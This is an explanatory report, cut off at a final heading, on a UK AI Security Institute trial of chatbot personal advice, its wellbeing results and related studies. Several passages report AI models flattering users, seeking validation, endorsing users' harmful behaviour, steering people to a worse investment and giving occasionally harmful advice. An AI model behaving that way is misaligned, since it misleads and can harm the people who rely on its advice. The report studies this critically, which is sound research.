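# Acting on personal advice from AI chatbots without gains in wellbeing: the UK AI Security Institute trial

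## What did the trial test, and how was it run?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran a randomised trial of personal advice from chatbots. Between 75% and 79% of people who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot later reported acting on its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their wellbeing was no better than that of people who had talked to a chatbot about a hobby. 山下 (2026) reported these figures for the Japanese news site ITmedia in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*. They come from the enlarged version of the institute's paper, which appeared in August 2026 and covers 6,474 adults in the UK. The chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT.

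According to Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), a survey by a price-comparison company, 43% of UK adults have asked a chatbot for personal advice, most often about health, money or career. About 18% have acted on such advice without a second opinion, as have 40% of Gen Z. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports on polling that the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, released in October 2026. More than half of the adults who had turned to AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family.

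Such polls count a person who asked once the same as a person who asks every night, and records of actual use suggest that personal advice is a smaller part of chatbot use. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages. Practical guidance made up 28.8%, and some of that presumably concerned health and work, so the share for the trial's topics is probably higher than 1.9%. The habit also seems to be growing. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, classified 68,000 prompts from two public collections and found that people increasingly used LLMs as authorities on subjective personal questions between 2023 and 2026. They also examined the chat histories of 52 volunteers, who were often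 unaware that they used LLMs this way.

Much less was known about what people do after the chat ends. Researchers had checked LLMs' medical and legal answers, often finding mistakes, and had tested chatbots built for mental-health support. Others had shown that talking with an AI can lift a person's mood for the moment. This work left open whether an ordinary consumer chatbot gives advice in line with professional practice, whether people follow that advice in their own lives, and whether they are better off some weeks later. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested all three in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*.

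### The researchers and the two versions of the paper

The 2025 version has ten authors. Nine of them, including the lead author Lennart Luettgau and the senior author Christopher Summerfield, give the institute as their affiliation. The tenth, Max Rollwage, works for Limbic AI, a company that makes AI for mental-health care, and Keno Juechems lists both organisations. Rollwage and Juechems conceived and designed the study with Luettgau and Summerfield, while other colleagues joined Luettgau in collecting the data and running the statistics. Limbic has some commercial interest in how general-purpose chatbots perform because it sells specialised mental-health tools, but neither author affiliated with the company did the analysis. The trial fits into a larger programme at the institute, whose Human Influence team has run dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants in two years, according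 to AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026).

The researchers posted the 2025 version in November. Its 2,302 participants all talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The enlarged version is the fourth revision of the same preprint, dated 26 August 2026, according to *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), an article on the Japanese personal website ぱふぅ家のホームページ. The revision brings the total to 6,474 participants and adds two models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The topics, the 20-minute conversation and the variations in the chatbot's instructions are the same.

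In the first round, the researchers used the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, which was more than a year old when participants talked to it, and the results could have been specific to that model. They then added other models and found the same pattern with models from three developers, which makes that unlikely. Developers have since released stronger models than any of the three.

### A participant's route through the trial

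Luettgau and colleagues ran the first round in July 2025, and the details and figures below come from the 2025 version. They recruited participants between 3 and 10 July through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research, and the sample broadly matched the UK census. They excluded seven people who appeared to have used another AI to write their side of the conversation, leaving 2,302 participants. They based the sample size on similar studies, without formally calculating how many participants they needed.

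Participants first completed a long set of questionnaires, including two-question screens for depression and anxiety and scales for physical symptoms, sleep, life satisfaction, social life, feelings about work and current mood. The researchers later combined 90 of these items into a single wellbeing score using factor analysis, a method that identifies what is shared by answers that tend to rise and fall together. They derived the formula from the first set of answers and applied it unchanged to the later ones, so that scores from different dates are comparable. The score accounts for 27.3% of the variation in the answers. That is a fair amount for one number based on such varied questions, but a change in sleep alone, for example, could leave the score almost unchanged.

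The participant then chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions on that topic, to steer them towards one issue to talk about. The questions covered issues such as tiredness, unexplained pain and drinking more than one would like for health; loneliness, grief and betrayal for relationships; and bullying, boredom and debt for careers. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions only after these questions. People who talked about hobbies had therefore also picked a personal topic and thought about it, which kept the groups alike until the chat began.

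The chat lasted 20 minutes. Participants knew they were talking to an LLM, and the researchers had told them to treat its advice with caution. Immediately afterwards, they repeated the mood and wellbeing questionnaires, rated how concrete, safe and surprising the advice was, and said whether they meant to follow it.

The second session opened on 17 July, two to three weeks after the first, and pay rose from £12 to £18 an hour to encourage people to return. Participants filled in the questionnaires a third time and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice. They also rated, on a five-point scale, whether the advice they followed had made them feel better. Of the 2,302 participants, 2,190 (about 95%) returned, and the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between conditions. With so few missing, dropout is unlikely to explain the results. The measure of advice-following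 is weaker because it relies entirely on self-report.

### The eight advice conditions

Eight of the nine conditions form the advice group. They differed in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. Luettgau and colleagues varied three features of the prompt, each with two settings, and used all eight combinations. Every participant in the group therefore counts towards all three comparisons. To measure the effect of personalisation, for instance, the researchers could compare the half of the group whose chatbot had personal information with the half whose chatbot had none.

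| Feature | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompting | Minimal: act as a helpful assistant with therapeutic and medical expertise, and keep the user safe | Safety-oriented: give only evidence-based advice, check for contraindications, make decisions jointly with the user, refer to experts or helplines |
| Actionability | General: engage like a good friend and offer any advice that could help | Actionable: engage like a skilled counsellor, therapist or physician, and offer specific steps the user can take |
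| Personalisation | No additional information | The user's demographics, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem |

An imaginary participant might choose health and write that she often has difficulty sleeping, which is one of the 16 questions. With the first setting of every feature, the chatbot might sympathise and suggest that she wind down earlier in the evening. The actionable prompt would push it to suggest something she could do that night, such as avoiding coffee for a few hours before bed, an example given in the prompt. With the safety-oriented prompt, it should ask about her medical history before suggesting anything, and refer her to a doctor if the problem was beyond its competence. With personalisation, it would already have her age and anxiety score when she typed her first message.

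The conditions differed less than their labels suggest. The minimal safety prompt still included an instruction to keep the user safe, and the model without personalisation still received the participant's topic and her answer to one question about it. The actionable setting changed both the concreteness of the advice and the role the chatbot played, so any effect would have been hard to attribute to either one.

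To check how far the prompts had worked, the researchers used an autograder, an LLM that classifies text, to measure the share of the chatbot's replies that contained advice. The actionable prompt raised that share by about two percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 4), and the safety-oriented prompt lowered it by about four. Personalisation made no reliable difference. The amount of advice is only one aspect of a conversation, but if safety prompting or actionability turns out to have no effect on what people did, the reason may be that the trial did not vary them very much.

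### What the hobby group can and cannot show

The ninth condition is the hobby group, who spent their 20 minutes talking with the same model about a hobby or interest. In the 2025 version, this group had 256 people, compared with 2,046 in the advice group. An attentive conversation partner may cheer people up whatever the subject, and people may also report feeling better simply because they are taking part in a study. Both influences act on both groups, so subtracting one group's result from the other's should cancel them out, leaving the effect of discussing a personal problem beyond that of chatting with an AI.

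The hobby group is an imperfect control. GPT-4o gave these participants advice too, about 0.4 pieces per exchange, so they could also report having followed it. Their chatbot had a bare prompt, with no role as friend or therapist and no instruction to help with anything, and its replies were about 100 words shorter on average. The other group's chatbot was primed to help with a problem, so some of any difference between the groups could come from the priming rather than the subject of conversation.

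A larger limit is that the trial had no comparison group that took their problems to a friend, a doctor or a careers adviser, and none that went without a conversation. It therefore cannot show whether a chatbot's advice does less good than a person's, or whether it is better than doing nothing. The difference between the trial's two groups would be zero if both kinds of chat had helped people equally, but also if neither had helped at all.

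*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) included both of the missing comparisons, but for a much smaller decision. Participants decided on a donation after discussing it with an AI chatbot, after discussing it with another person, or after receiving no advice. They judged the AI advisers more trustworthy, more convincing and more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree) than the human ones. Donations did not differ across the three conditions. A donation is very different from a decision about a job or a marriage, and the experiment provides little evidence about wellbeing weeks later, but it shows that a trial with a human adviser and a no-advice group is feasible.

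### The harmful-advice filter

Some participants were likely to bring real distress to the conversation, so the researchers placed a filter between the model and the person. To build it, they first worked with nine expert advisers, including doctors, therapists and life coaches, to write rubrics for grading advice from 0 (insignificant harm) to 4 (severe harm). Harm meant a departure from best practice that could injure someone physically or psychologically. The team then used GPT-4 to generate 6,707 questions and replies on medicine, mental health, relationships and careers. Two professionals graded each example independently, and a third stepped in when their grades were more than one point apart.

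The professionals did not agree very well on how harmful the advice was. Luettgau and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was .35 for medical advice, .25 for careers, .23 for relationships and .11, only slightly above chance, for mental health. The researchers discarded the grades of the professionals who agreed least with their colleagues and removed the examples that drew the most disagreement, which left 6,274.

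They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, by training it further on these graded examples. It picked the exact harm level out of five 70% of the time. When it only had to separate safe advice (levels 0 and 1) from harmful advice (levels 3 and 4), it was right 96% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-4o with no special training. The 96% figure is somewhat generous because the test left out much of the borderline advice that a filter is most likely to misjudge. The 440 test examples included none from level 2, the middle of the scale, and the most disputed cases had already been removed.

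The filter checked every reply before the participant saw it. If it flagged one, the chatbot generated another. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand, and in the 2025 version they judged 0.09% of all the model's utterances to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants, just under 1%, would have seen at least one. The safety-oriented prompt did not measurably reduce the number.

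For the enlarged version, ぱふぅ家のホームページ puts harmful replies at 0.33% of all replies and the participants who received them at 73, or 1.13%. The share of replies more than tripled, while the share of people barely changed. Perhaps the harmful replies were concentrated in fewer conversations, or the two figures were counted differently, for instance with and without the manual check.

At least in the 2025 version, the 0.09% covers only the replies that the filter caught. Any harmful reply it missed went straight to the participant. The researchers added the filter for the trial, and people who use a chatbot at home do not have it, so the findings on wellbeing describe chatbots with most of their worst advice removed.

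## How many people acted on the advice, and what made it more likely?

In the enlarged version, 74.6% to 79.3% of participants in the advice conditions reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 55.4% in the hobby group, according to 山下. Luettgau and colleagues had reported 75.6% and 59.5% in the 2025 version. The gap in 2025 was 16 percentage points, with a 95% probability under the statistical model that the true effect was between 10 and 22 points. In the enlarged version, the gap was 19 to 24 points, depending on the condition. The two results are not independent because the first 2,302 participants are in both versions and make up more than a third of the enlarged sample.

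Three quarters of the people in the advice conditions said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did more than half of those who chatted about a hobby. People evidently often said yes to this question whatever they had talked about, so the difference between the two figures is a better measure of what the advice conditions added than the three quarters alone.

The table sets out the main rates. Those in the last five rows of the enlarged version come from ぱふぅ家のホームページ.

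| Participants | 2025 version | Enlarged version |
|---|---|---|
| Advice group | 75.6% | 74.6% to 79.3% across conditions |
| Hobby group | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Discussed health | 73.0% | 70.9% |
| Discussed relationships | 70.5% | 64.5% |
| Discussed careers | 64.8% | 61.4% |
| Most severe problems | 62% | 64% |
| High-stakes advice | over 60% | over 65% |

In both versions, the rates for all three topics are lower than the overall rate for the advice group, apparently because the researchers calculated them on a different base. It is therefore safer to compare the topics with each other than with the overall rate. Participants acted on health advice most often and career advice least often both times. The difference between those two was statistically reliable in the 2025 version, while relationships did not differ clearly from either. Participants chose their own topic, so those who picked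 careers may already have differed from the others. Two or three weeks is also a short time to act on career advice, which often depends on an employer, whereas someone can follow health advice such as going to bed earlier the same night.

### What the random assignment showed

Of the three features that the researchers varied at random, only personalisation made a reliable difference. In the 2025 version, 77.7% of participants followed the advice when the chatbot had extra information about them, compared with 73.6% when it didn't, a difference of about one person in 25. The 95% interval for this difference runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to about twice the estimate.

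Luettgau and colleagues think personalisation let the chatbot fit its advice to the user's situation, which made the advice more feasible and useful. The trial gives this some indirect support. Personalisation did not measurably change how much advice the chatbot gave, and it lengthened the average reply by less than two words, so people in the personalised half did not just have more suggestions to choose from. But they may also have trusted a chatbot that seemed to know them more, whether or not its advice was better. The trial cannot separate these two explanations.

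Neither 山下 nor ぱふぅ家のホームページ reports whether the effect persisted in the enlarged version, but the published range limits how large it can have been. Four of the eight conditions had personalisation, and all eight rates fell within 4.7 points of each other, so the average rates with and without personalisation cannot have differed by more than that.

Safety prompting and actionability had no reliable effect on advice-following, alone or in combination. The evidence on actionability is weak because the instruction to offer specific steps made replies about 42 words longer but barely changed how many contained advice, so participants received plenty of advice either way. Still, participants who rated the advice as more concrete were also no more likely to follow it, once the researchers had accounted for their other ratings.

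### Which people followed, and which advice

The researchers also looked for other differences between participants who followed the advice and those who didn't. These results are correlations, all from the 2025 version. Participants steered their own conversations, so someone keen to change something may both get different advice from a chatbot and be more likely to act on it.

The best predictor of following the advice was how strongly participants said they intended to, immediately after the chat. Each extra point on the intention scale nearly doubled the odds of following it (the chance of following divided by the chance of not following). This could mean that people did what they intended, which would support their later reports of following the advice. But they may merely have wanted their second answer to match their first, in which case the link gives those reports less support.

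People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, with odds about 14% higher for each point on the surprise scale. This is weak evidence that participants weren't mostly reporting things they would have done anyway, because people are unlikely to be surprised by a suggestion to do what they had already planned. Ratings of how safe the advice was, or how valuable it was to the participant, did not help predict whether people followed it once the model included intention.

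The odds of following the advice were about 63% higher for religious participants than for people without a religion. Given that 75% of participants followed the advice overall, this would mean that roughly 79% of religious participants and 70% of the others did so. Younger people and more experienced chatbot users were also more likely to follow it, but each step on the scale changed the odds by only 8% or 9%, and the uncertainty intervals almost reached zero. Gender and education made no reliable difference. Luettgau and colleagues do not know why some groups followed the advice more often. Perhaps these groups raised problems for which a chatbot can easily suggest something practical, talked to it in ways that brought out better advice, or were more inclined to follow its recommendations.

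Overall, sycophancy was not reliably linked to whether people followed the advice. The researchers then split the measure into five behaviours and found a link for flattery (unnecessary compliments) and validation seeking (replies that seem designed mainly to win the user's approval), but not for the other three. Each additional point on the four-level scale was associated with about 50% higher odds of following the advice for flattery and about 60% higher odds for validation seeking.

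Both links need to be tested again on new data. The researchers looked at the five behaviours only after finding no link for the overall measure, which makes a chance finding more likely. GPT-4o also wrote the replies and served as the autograder that scored them.

### Did people follow high-stakes advice as readily?

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not adjust their reliance on AI advice to the stakes. They base this on two scores. The severity score combines the participant's and an autograder's ratings of how serious the user's problem is. For the stakes score, an autograder picked out the most important piece of advice in each conversation and rated how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the advised action was. A small purchase would score low, and a divorce very high.

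People were most likely to follow advice on moderately severe problems and least likely on the most severe ones, although 62% still did so. Severe problems did not necessarily lead to drastic advice, as the correlation between severity and stakes was only .18. Someone in a crisis who followed a suggestion to ring a helpline would count among the 62%, and few people would call that over-reliance.

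The 2025 version shows no reliable trend with stakes, but it does not rule one out. It estimated that people followed advice less often as the stakes rose, with a 95% interval from a 16% fall in the odds of following to a 1% rise for each unit of the stakes score. In the enlarged version, following fell slightly as importance rose, according to ぱふぅ家のホームページ. People therefore seem to adjust a little, and the claim that they do not adjust at all is probably too strong.

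The evidence is most limited for the highest-stakes advice. Only seven participants in the 2025 version were in the top band of stakes, too few for the researchers to plot. The stakes score may also apply to a different piece of advice from the one a participant reported following. If a chatbot suggested leaving a job and updating a CV, a person who only updated the CV could be recorded as having followed high-stakes advice.

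Following important advice is sensible when the advice is good, so even a perfectly flat trend would not prove poor judgement. A better test is whether people reject bad advice, but the trial's filter removed the worst advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised language models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. Participants seldom adopted the badly justified advice, so they were not following the AI blindly.

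### What a yes may mean

The researchers recorded advice-following as yes or no, and the 2025 version does not give the question's wording. A participant who received five suggestions for sleeping better and only skipped one evening coffee could truthfully have said yes. The headline rate could therefore reflect large changes in people's lives or very small ones.

The advice group also had more advice to act on, since the share of chatbot replies containing advice was about 52 percentage points higher than in the hobby group. Within the advice group, people who followed advice had received somewhat more of it than those who did not, as would be expected if each suggestion gave them another chance to find something worth doing. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect the amount of advice given rather than a greater readiness to follow advice on personal matters.

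Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered what they did or given the answer that seemed desirable. Comparison with the hobby group partly addresses this, because a general tendency to say yes would raise the rates in both groups without changing the difference between them. The comparison would not help if people felt more pressure to report progress on a personal problem than on a hobby.

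People who said they followed the advice may not have acted because of it. Someone who had been meaning to see a doctor might have gone anyway. The hobby group cannot settle this, because its members' answers concerned advice about a hobby, although they had also picked a personal problem before the chat. There is no comparison of how much the two groups did about their personal problems.

The authors add that they studied only one country and a general population whose problems were mostly low-stakes. They were surprised that so many people acted on the advice, because in earlier research people took human advice selectively and often resisted advice from algorithms. But the trial had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show that people follow chatbots more readily than they follow each other.

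### Advice and recorded decisions

Experiments that record a decision directly avoid the problem of self-report. In several of them, AI advice clearly changed what people did with money.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Presenting the chatbot as belonging to a bank and disclosing its interest did not weaken the effect. Human advisers with a financial incentive also influenced participants' choices, but significantly less.

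This experiment is informative because the chatbot led many people to a plainly worse answer, as well as helping people find one they would have reached with some thought. That doesn't fit easily with the finding on badly justified moral advice. Perhaps people can spot a poor argument about right and wrong more easily than one about funds.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three paid experiments in which 1,176 participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than the professional's and were more satisfied with them. Yet when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, a majority picked the professional. Seeing interim investment results weakened ChatGPT's advantage, because the results distracted participants from the quality of the recommendation.

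Musso's *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* describes two earlier experiments at City, University of London that found a similar split between preference and behaviour. Musso and Kappes (2023) asked 138 people in the first experiment and 578 in the second whether they preferred an AI or a human adviser. Participants then played a paid investment game with advice from one or the other, over 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. They preferred human advice, but the AI's advice influenced their investments just as much.

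The pattern was the opposite in Cheung's donation experiment, where participants thought more highly of the AI advisers than of the human ones, but neither kind changed how much participants donated.

These results are compatible because liking an adviser is different from being influenced by one. The kind of decision probably matters too. How much to give depends on a person's values, and most people can decide it without expertise, while an investor who cannot tell which fund is better has more reason to rely on advice. Averages can also hide influence, since the mean donation may not change if a conversation leads some people to give more and others less.

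Personal problems lie somewhere between the two. A person with insomnia knows her own life better than any chatbot, but she may not know what helps people sleep. The investment experiments make it plausible that many participants in the trial really acted on what they read. But people in those experiments made their choices during the experiment itself, while the trial's participants had weeks to forget the advice, lose interest or hear something different from a friend.

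## Did the advice improve people's wellbeing?

Two to three weeks after the chat, the advice group was no better off than the hobby group. According to ぱふぅ家のホームページ, this was true of all three models in the enlarged version. The detailed results come from the 2025 version. Luettgau and colleagues asked participants whether the advice had helped, compared the two groups' wellbeing scores, and counted the people whose depression or anxiety had clearly worsened.

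### Participants' own opinion

When asked "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", both groups gave about the same average rating on a scale of one to five. Safety prompting, actionability and personalisation did not change the average. People who had followed the advice gave ratings about one point higher than people who had not, but the gap was just as large for advice about hobbies.

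But participants may have judged hobby advice by a lower standard. A good tip about gardening and a good suggestion about a failing marriage could both earn a four, even if the second mattered far more. Few people seem to have chosen the two lowest ratings, which limited how much the groups' ratings could differ. The question was also worded as if everyone had followed the advice, so the answers of people who hadn't are hard to interpret. Reports on the enlarged version do not cover this question.

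### The wellbeing score

The wellbeing score avoids these problems because it does not depend on what people thought of the advice. One unit is roughly one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. The table shows differences in how much the score changed from before the chat, with 95% intervals in brackets. All figures are from the 2025 version.

| Comparison | Right after the chat | Two to three weeks later |
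|---|---|---|
| Advice group minus hobby group | −.09 (−.15 to −.03) | −.02 (−.07 to .04) |
| Advice group with personalisation minus hobby group | −.07 (−.13 to −.01) | .00 (−.06 to .06) |
| Followers minus non-followers, advice group | .05 (.01 to .09) | .11 (.06 to .15) |
| Followers minus non-followers, hobby group | .13 (.03 to .24) | .17 (.06 to .28) |

According to the abstract of the 2025 version, personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being", but in the discussion section the researchers write that the conversations "temporarily boosted well-being". These statements can both be true if both groups felt better after the chat and the advice group improved less, because the abstract's figure, −.09, is a comparison with the hobby group. Reports on the enlarged version describe this pattern. ぱふぅ家のホームページ writes that wellbeing rose in both groups right after the chat, and 山下 that it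 was lower in the advice group at that point, before both groups returned to their original level. A smaller rise is unsurprising, since most people would find 20 minutes discussing debt or grief less cheering than discussing a hobby.

By the second session the difference had shrunk to −.02, and the upper end of the interval was .04. A benefit of .04 would move a person from the middle of a group of 100 up by one or two places. The trial therefore rules out all but a very small average advantage over a chat about hobbies, at least on this score.

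The estimate is this precise partly because people's scores were very stable. The correlation between any two of the three measurements was at least .89, so people who started with high wellbeing nearly always still had it weeks later. This stability makes small differences between groups easier to detect, but it also suggests the score mostly reflects lasting features of a person's life, which a single conversation is unlikely to change much.

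### The small benefit of personalisation

Within the advice group, people whose chatbot had extra information about them scored .05 higher at follow-up than those whose chatbot had none (95% interval .01 to .08). The advice group as a whole scored .02 below the hobby group, so the personalised half was about level with the hobby group and the other half was between .04 and .05 below it.

Luettgau and colleagues think that personalisation probably offset a loss of wellbeing from discussing personal problems rather than adding a real benefit. That is plausible, but the evidence for any lasting loss is weak, because the overall difference of −.02 could easily be due to chance. The benefit of personalisation is also small, and its interval comes close to zero. The reports on the enlarged version do not say whether this benefit appeared again.

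### Depression and anxiety

An average can stay the same while a few people get much worse. To check for this, the researchers used two-question screens for depression and anxiety, each scored from 0 to 6. They counted people whose score rose from below 3 to at least 3, the usual threshold for a possible disorder, and people whose score rose by at least 2 points. About 6% to 8% of participants in each condition got worse by these standards.

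The rates were very similar in the hobby group, which makes them less alarming. Some people's mood worsens in any period of a few weeks, and one bad day can affect the result of a two-question test. However, the hobby group had only 256 people, so 6% to 8% of it is at most about 20 people. By a rough calculation, the trial could easily have missed a difference of two or three percentage points, which would matter a great deal among hundreds of millions of chatbot users. The paper on the enlarged version reports no evidence that wellbeing worsened widely among typical users, but gives no figures for these thresholds.

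### Why followers gained more than non-followers

In the advice group, wellbeing scores improved by .11 more among people who said they had followed the advice than among those who had not. This difference does not by itself show that the advice worked, because the researchers could not randomly decide who would follow it. Someone who is ready to make changes may follow the advice and also feel better for other reasons. Others may report following the advice and feeling better because they think the researchers hope to hear it. Mood could also have affected whether people followed the advice, since someone who felt worse after the chat may have lacked the energy to act on it.

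Two details in the table support these explanations. The gap was at least as large in the hobby group, at .17, although advice about a hobby should help less with someone's sleep, work and relationships than advice about a personal problem. Followers in both groups also had higher wellbeing right after the chat, before they could have acted on the advice. In the advice group the gap then grew from .05 to .11, so acting on the advice may still have helped. 山下 reports that followers' wellbeing also rose in both groups in the enlarged version.

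The advice group did not come out ahead, even though it had more followers and followers gained more, because the difference in following was too small to have much effect on the average. Suppose, for illustration, that following a chatbot's advice causes a gain of .11, whatever the advice is about. The advice group had 16 percentage points more followers than the hobby group, so its average would be higher by .16 × .11, or about .02, which is well inside the interval of −.07 to .04. The trial would probably have found no difference between the groups even if following the advice did people some good.

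This calculation assumes that hobby advice helps as much as personal advice. If only personal advice helped, the hobby group would gain nothing, and the three quarters of the advice group who followed the advice would raise their group's average by about .08, which is twice the upper end of the interval. So if the two kinds of chat were otherwise equally good for people, the trial counts against the idea that personal advice gives its followers a benefit of this size that hobby advice does not.

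The researchers randomly assigned people to talk about a problem or a hobby, but let them decide for themselves whether to follow the advice. They found no detectable difference in wellbeing between the two groups. Because the trial compared conversation topics, this result does not show that following good advice is useless. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* goes further than the trial can when it takes the 2025 version to suggest that following AI advice is unlikely to improve a person's life.

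### Possible reasons for the null result

The simplest explanation is that one 20-minute conversation is too little to change how someone feels weeks later. The researchers also recruited from the general population rather than among patients, and most participants raised fairly minor problems. Solving these may barely affect overall wellbeing. Two or three weeks may also be too short for some advice to help, and because the score is broad, a benefit in one area, such as sleep, is harder to see.

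Both kinds of chat may have helped equally, but this explanation is less convincing for the follow-up, because by then both groups had returned to roughly their original level of wellbeing. Still, the trial had no group that went without a conversation, so nobody can be sure that wellbeing would have stayed level without one.

It is also possible that the advice was not very good, though the evidence on its quality is mixed. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they collected the top-rated comment and another highly rated one, and had GPT-4o and GPT-5 each write a reply. People with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, then compared the four replies without knowing who had written them. They ranked both models above the top human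 comment, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o, the model used in the first round of the UK trial, did better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

These results make it less likely that GPT-4o's advice was simply poor. But Kumar and colleagues admit that the raters they call experts may not technically be experts. The raters also judged only how the advice read, and nobody tried following it. Advice can be clear, sensible and kind but still tell people what they already know, as advice about sleep and exercise often does. Self-discipline is also a narrow subject, and the researchers had removed posts about crises and other distressing matters.

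Sycophancy is a more specific reason for doubt. Stanford (2026) reports an experiment in which AI models endorsed the user's position 49% more often than humans did, on general requests for advice and on personal dilemmas from Reddit. When users described harmful behaviour, the models endorsed it 47% of the time. A person who has treated a friend badly may need to be told so, and a chatbot that agrees with her could make her feel better without helping to repair the friendship.

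The short conversation, the mostly minor problems and the broad score seem enough to explain the null result, even if much of the advice was good. But trials by other researchers that lasted for weeks give little sign that more conversation would have helped.

### Trials that lasted for weeks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 UK adults to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal workings of Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and acted eager for a relationship. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal matters or UK politics, and gave some people's chatbots a memory of earlier conversations. Four of the researchers also worked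 on the advice trial.

After a month, people who had talked to the warmer versions had the same emotional health (a score combining depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) as those who had talked to the colder ones. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. Social health, which covered loneliness and social connections, did not reliably differ either. The warmer versions put people in a slightly better mood right after each conversation, but this effect faded over the month.

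People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 others who had talked to the AI only once, at the start of the month. The people who had discussed emotional matters for a month were no better or worse off than those who had talked once, while those who had discussed politics were better off. The researchers conclude that emotional conversations may have been a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. This comparison is weaker evidence because they did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. It is also unclear why discussing politics with a chatbot for a month should improve emotional health.

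These results closely resemble those of the advice trial. Emotional conversations raised people's reliance on the AI, a measure that included acting on its advice, by nearly 9 points on a 100-point scale compared with political conversations. The gap grew during the month, but emotional health did not improve. However, participants were not necessarily trying to solve a particular problem, so this trial is a better test of regular emotional conversation than of repeated advice.

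The memory feature had no effect on emotional or social health, which is a reason for caution about the small benefit of personalisation in the advice trial. *Tailored to you* describes a shorter experiment in which 992 people discussed relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the AI seemed to them more than personalisation did.

The style of the advice may matter more than the amount. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the United States. One group had no chatbot. The other participants discussed personal topics every other day with a chatbot that either affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them.

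People with the affirming chatbot felt better after their conversations than those with the neutral one, and more strongly intended to act on its advice. But they were less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, even though they spent just as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think that a chatbot which understands people without effort raises the standard by which they judge their friends and family. The difference is small, and the comparison is with a neutral chatbot rather than with no chatbot at all.

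Zhao and colleagues instead tested the effect of taking AI away. They paid 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met more people in person, and some described asking friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey.

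Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks, and those who expected a break to do them good may have answered accordingly. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships and personal reflection, so the experiment is weak evidence about personal advice. But its results did depend on the choice of measure. Loneliness fell while mood and broader psychological wellbeing did not measurably change, and a single wellbeing score like the one in the advice trial could have missed such an effect.

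## What does this mean for AI's influence over life decisions?

In the 2025 version, Luettgau and colleagues argue that developers should build robust safeguards into chatbots instead of relying on users' discretion, because people followed high-stakes advice about as readily as lower-stakes advice. They also want careful oversight of features that give a chatbot memory or other information about the user, because personalisation made people more likely to follow its advice.

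The stakes result is uncertain, since people in the enlarged version followed important advice slightly less often, but the case for developer safeguards does not depend on it. Even someone who thinks carefully about a big decision may be unable to tell good advice from bad, whereas a developer can check replies before anyone reads them. The trial also suggests that a separate filter is more promising than safety prompting, which did not measurably reduce harmful replies. The smallest version of the researchers' filter, built on a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), separated safe from harmful advice about as accurately as a version built on a model with 70 billion, so a safeguard of this kind could be cheap to run.

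The case for overseeing memory is weaker because it rests on a small and uncertain effect. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger in real products, which can draw on dozens or hundreds of earlier conversations. That is plausible, but longer experiments have not clearly confirmed it.

### Taking advice and being persuaded

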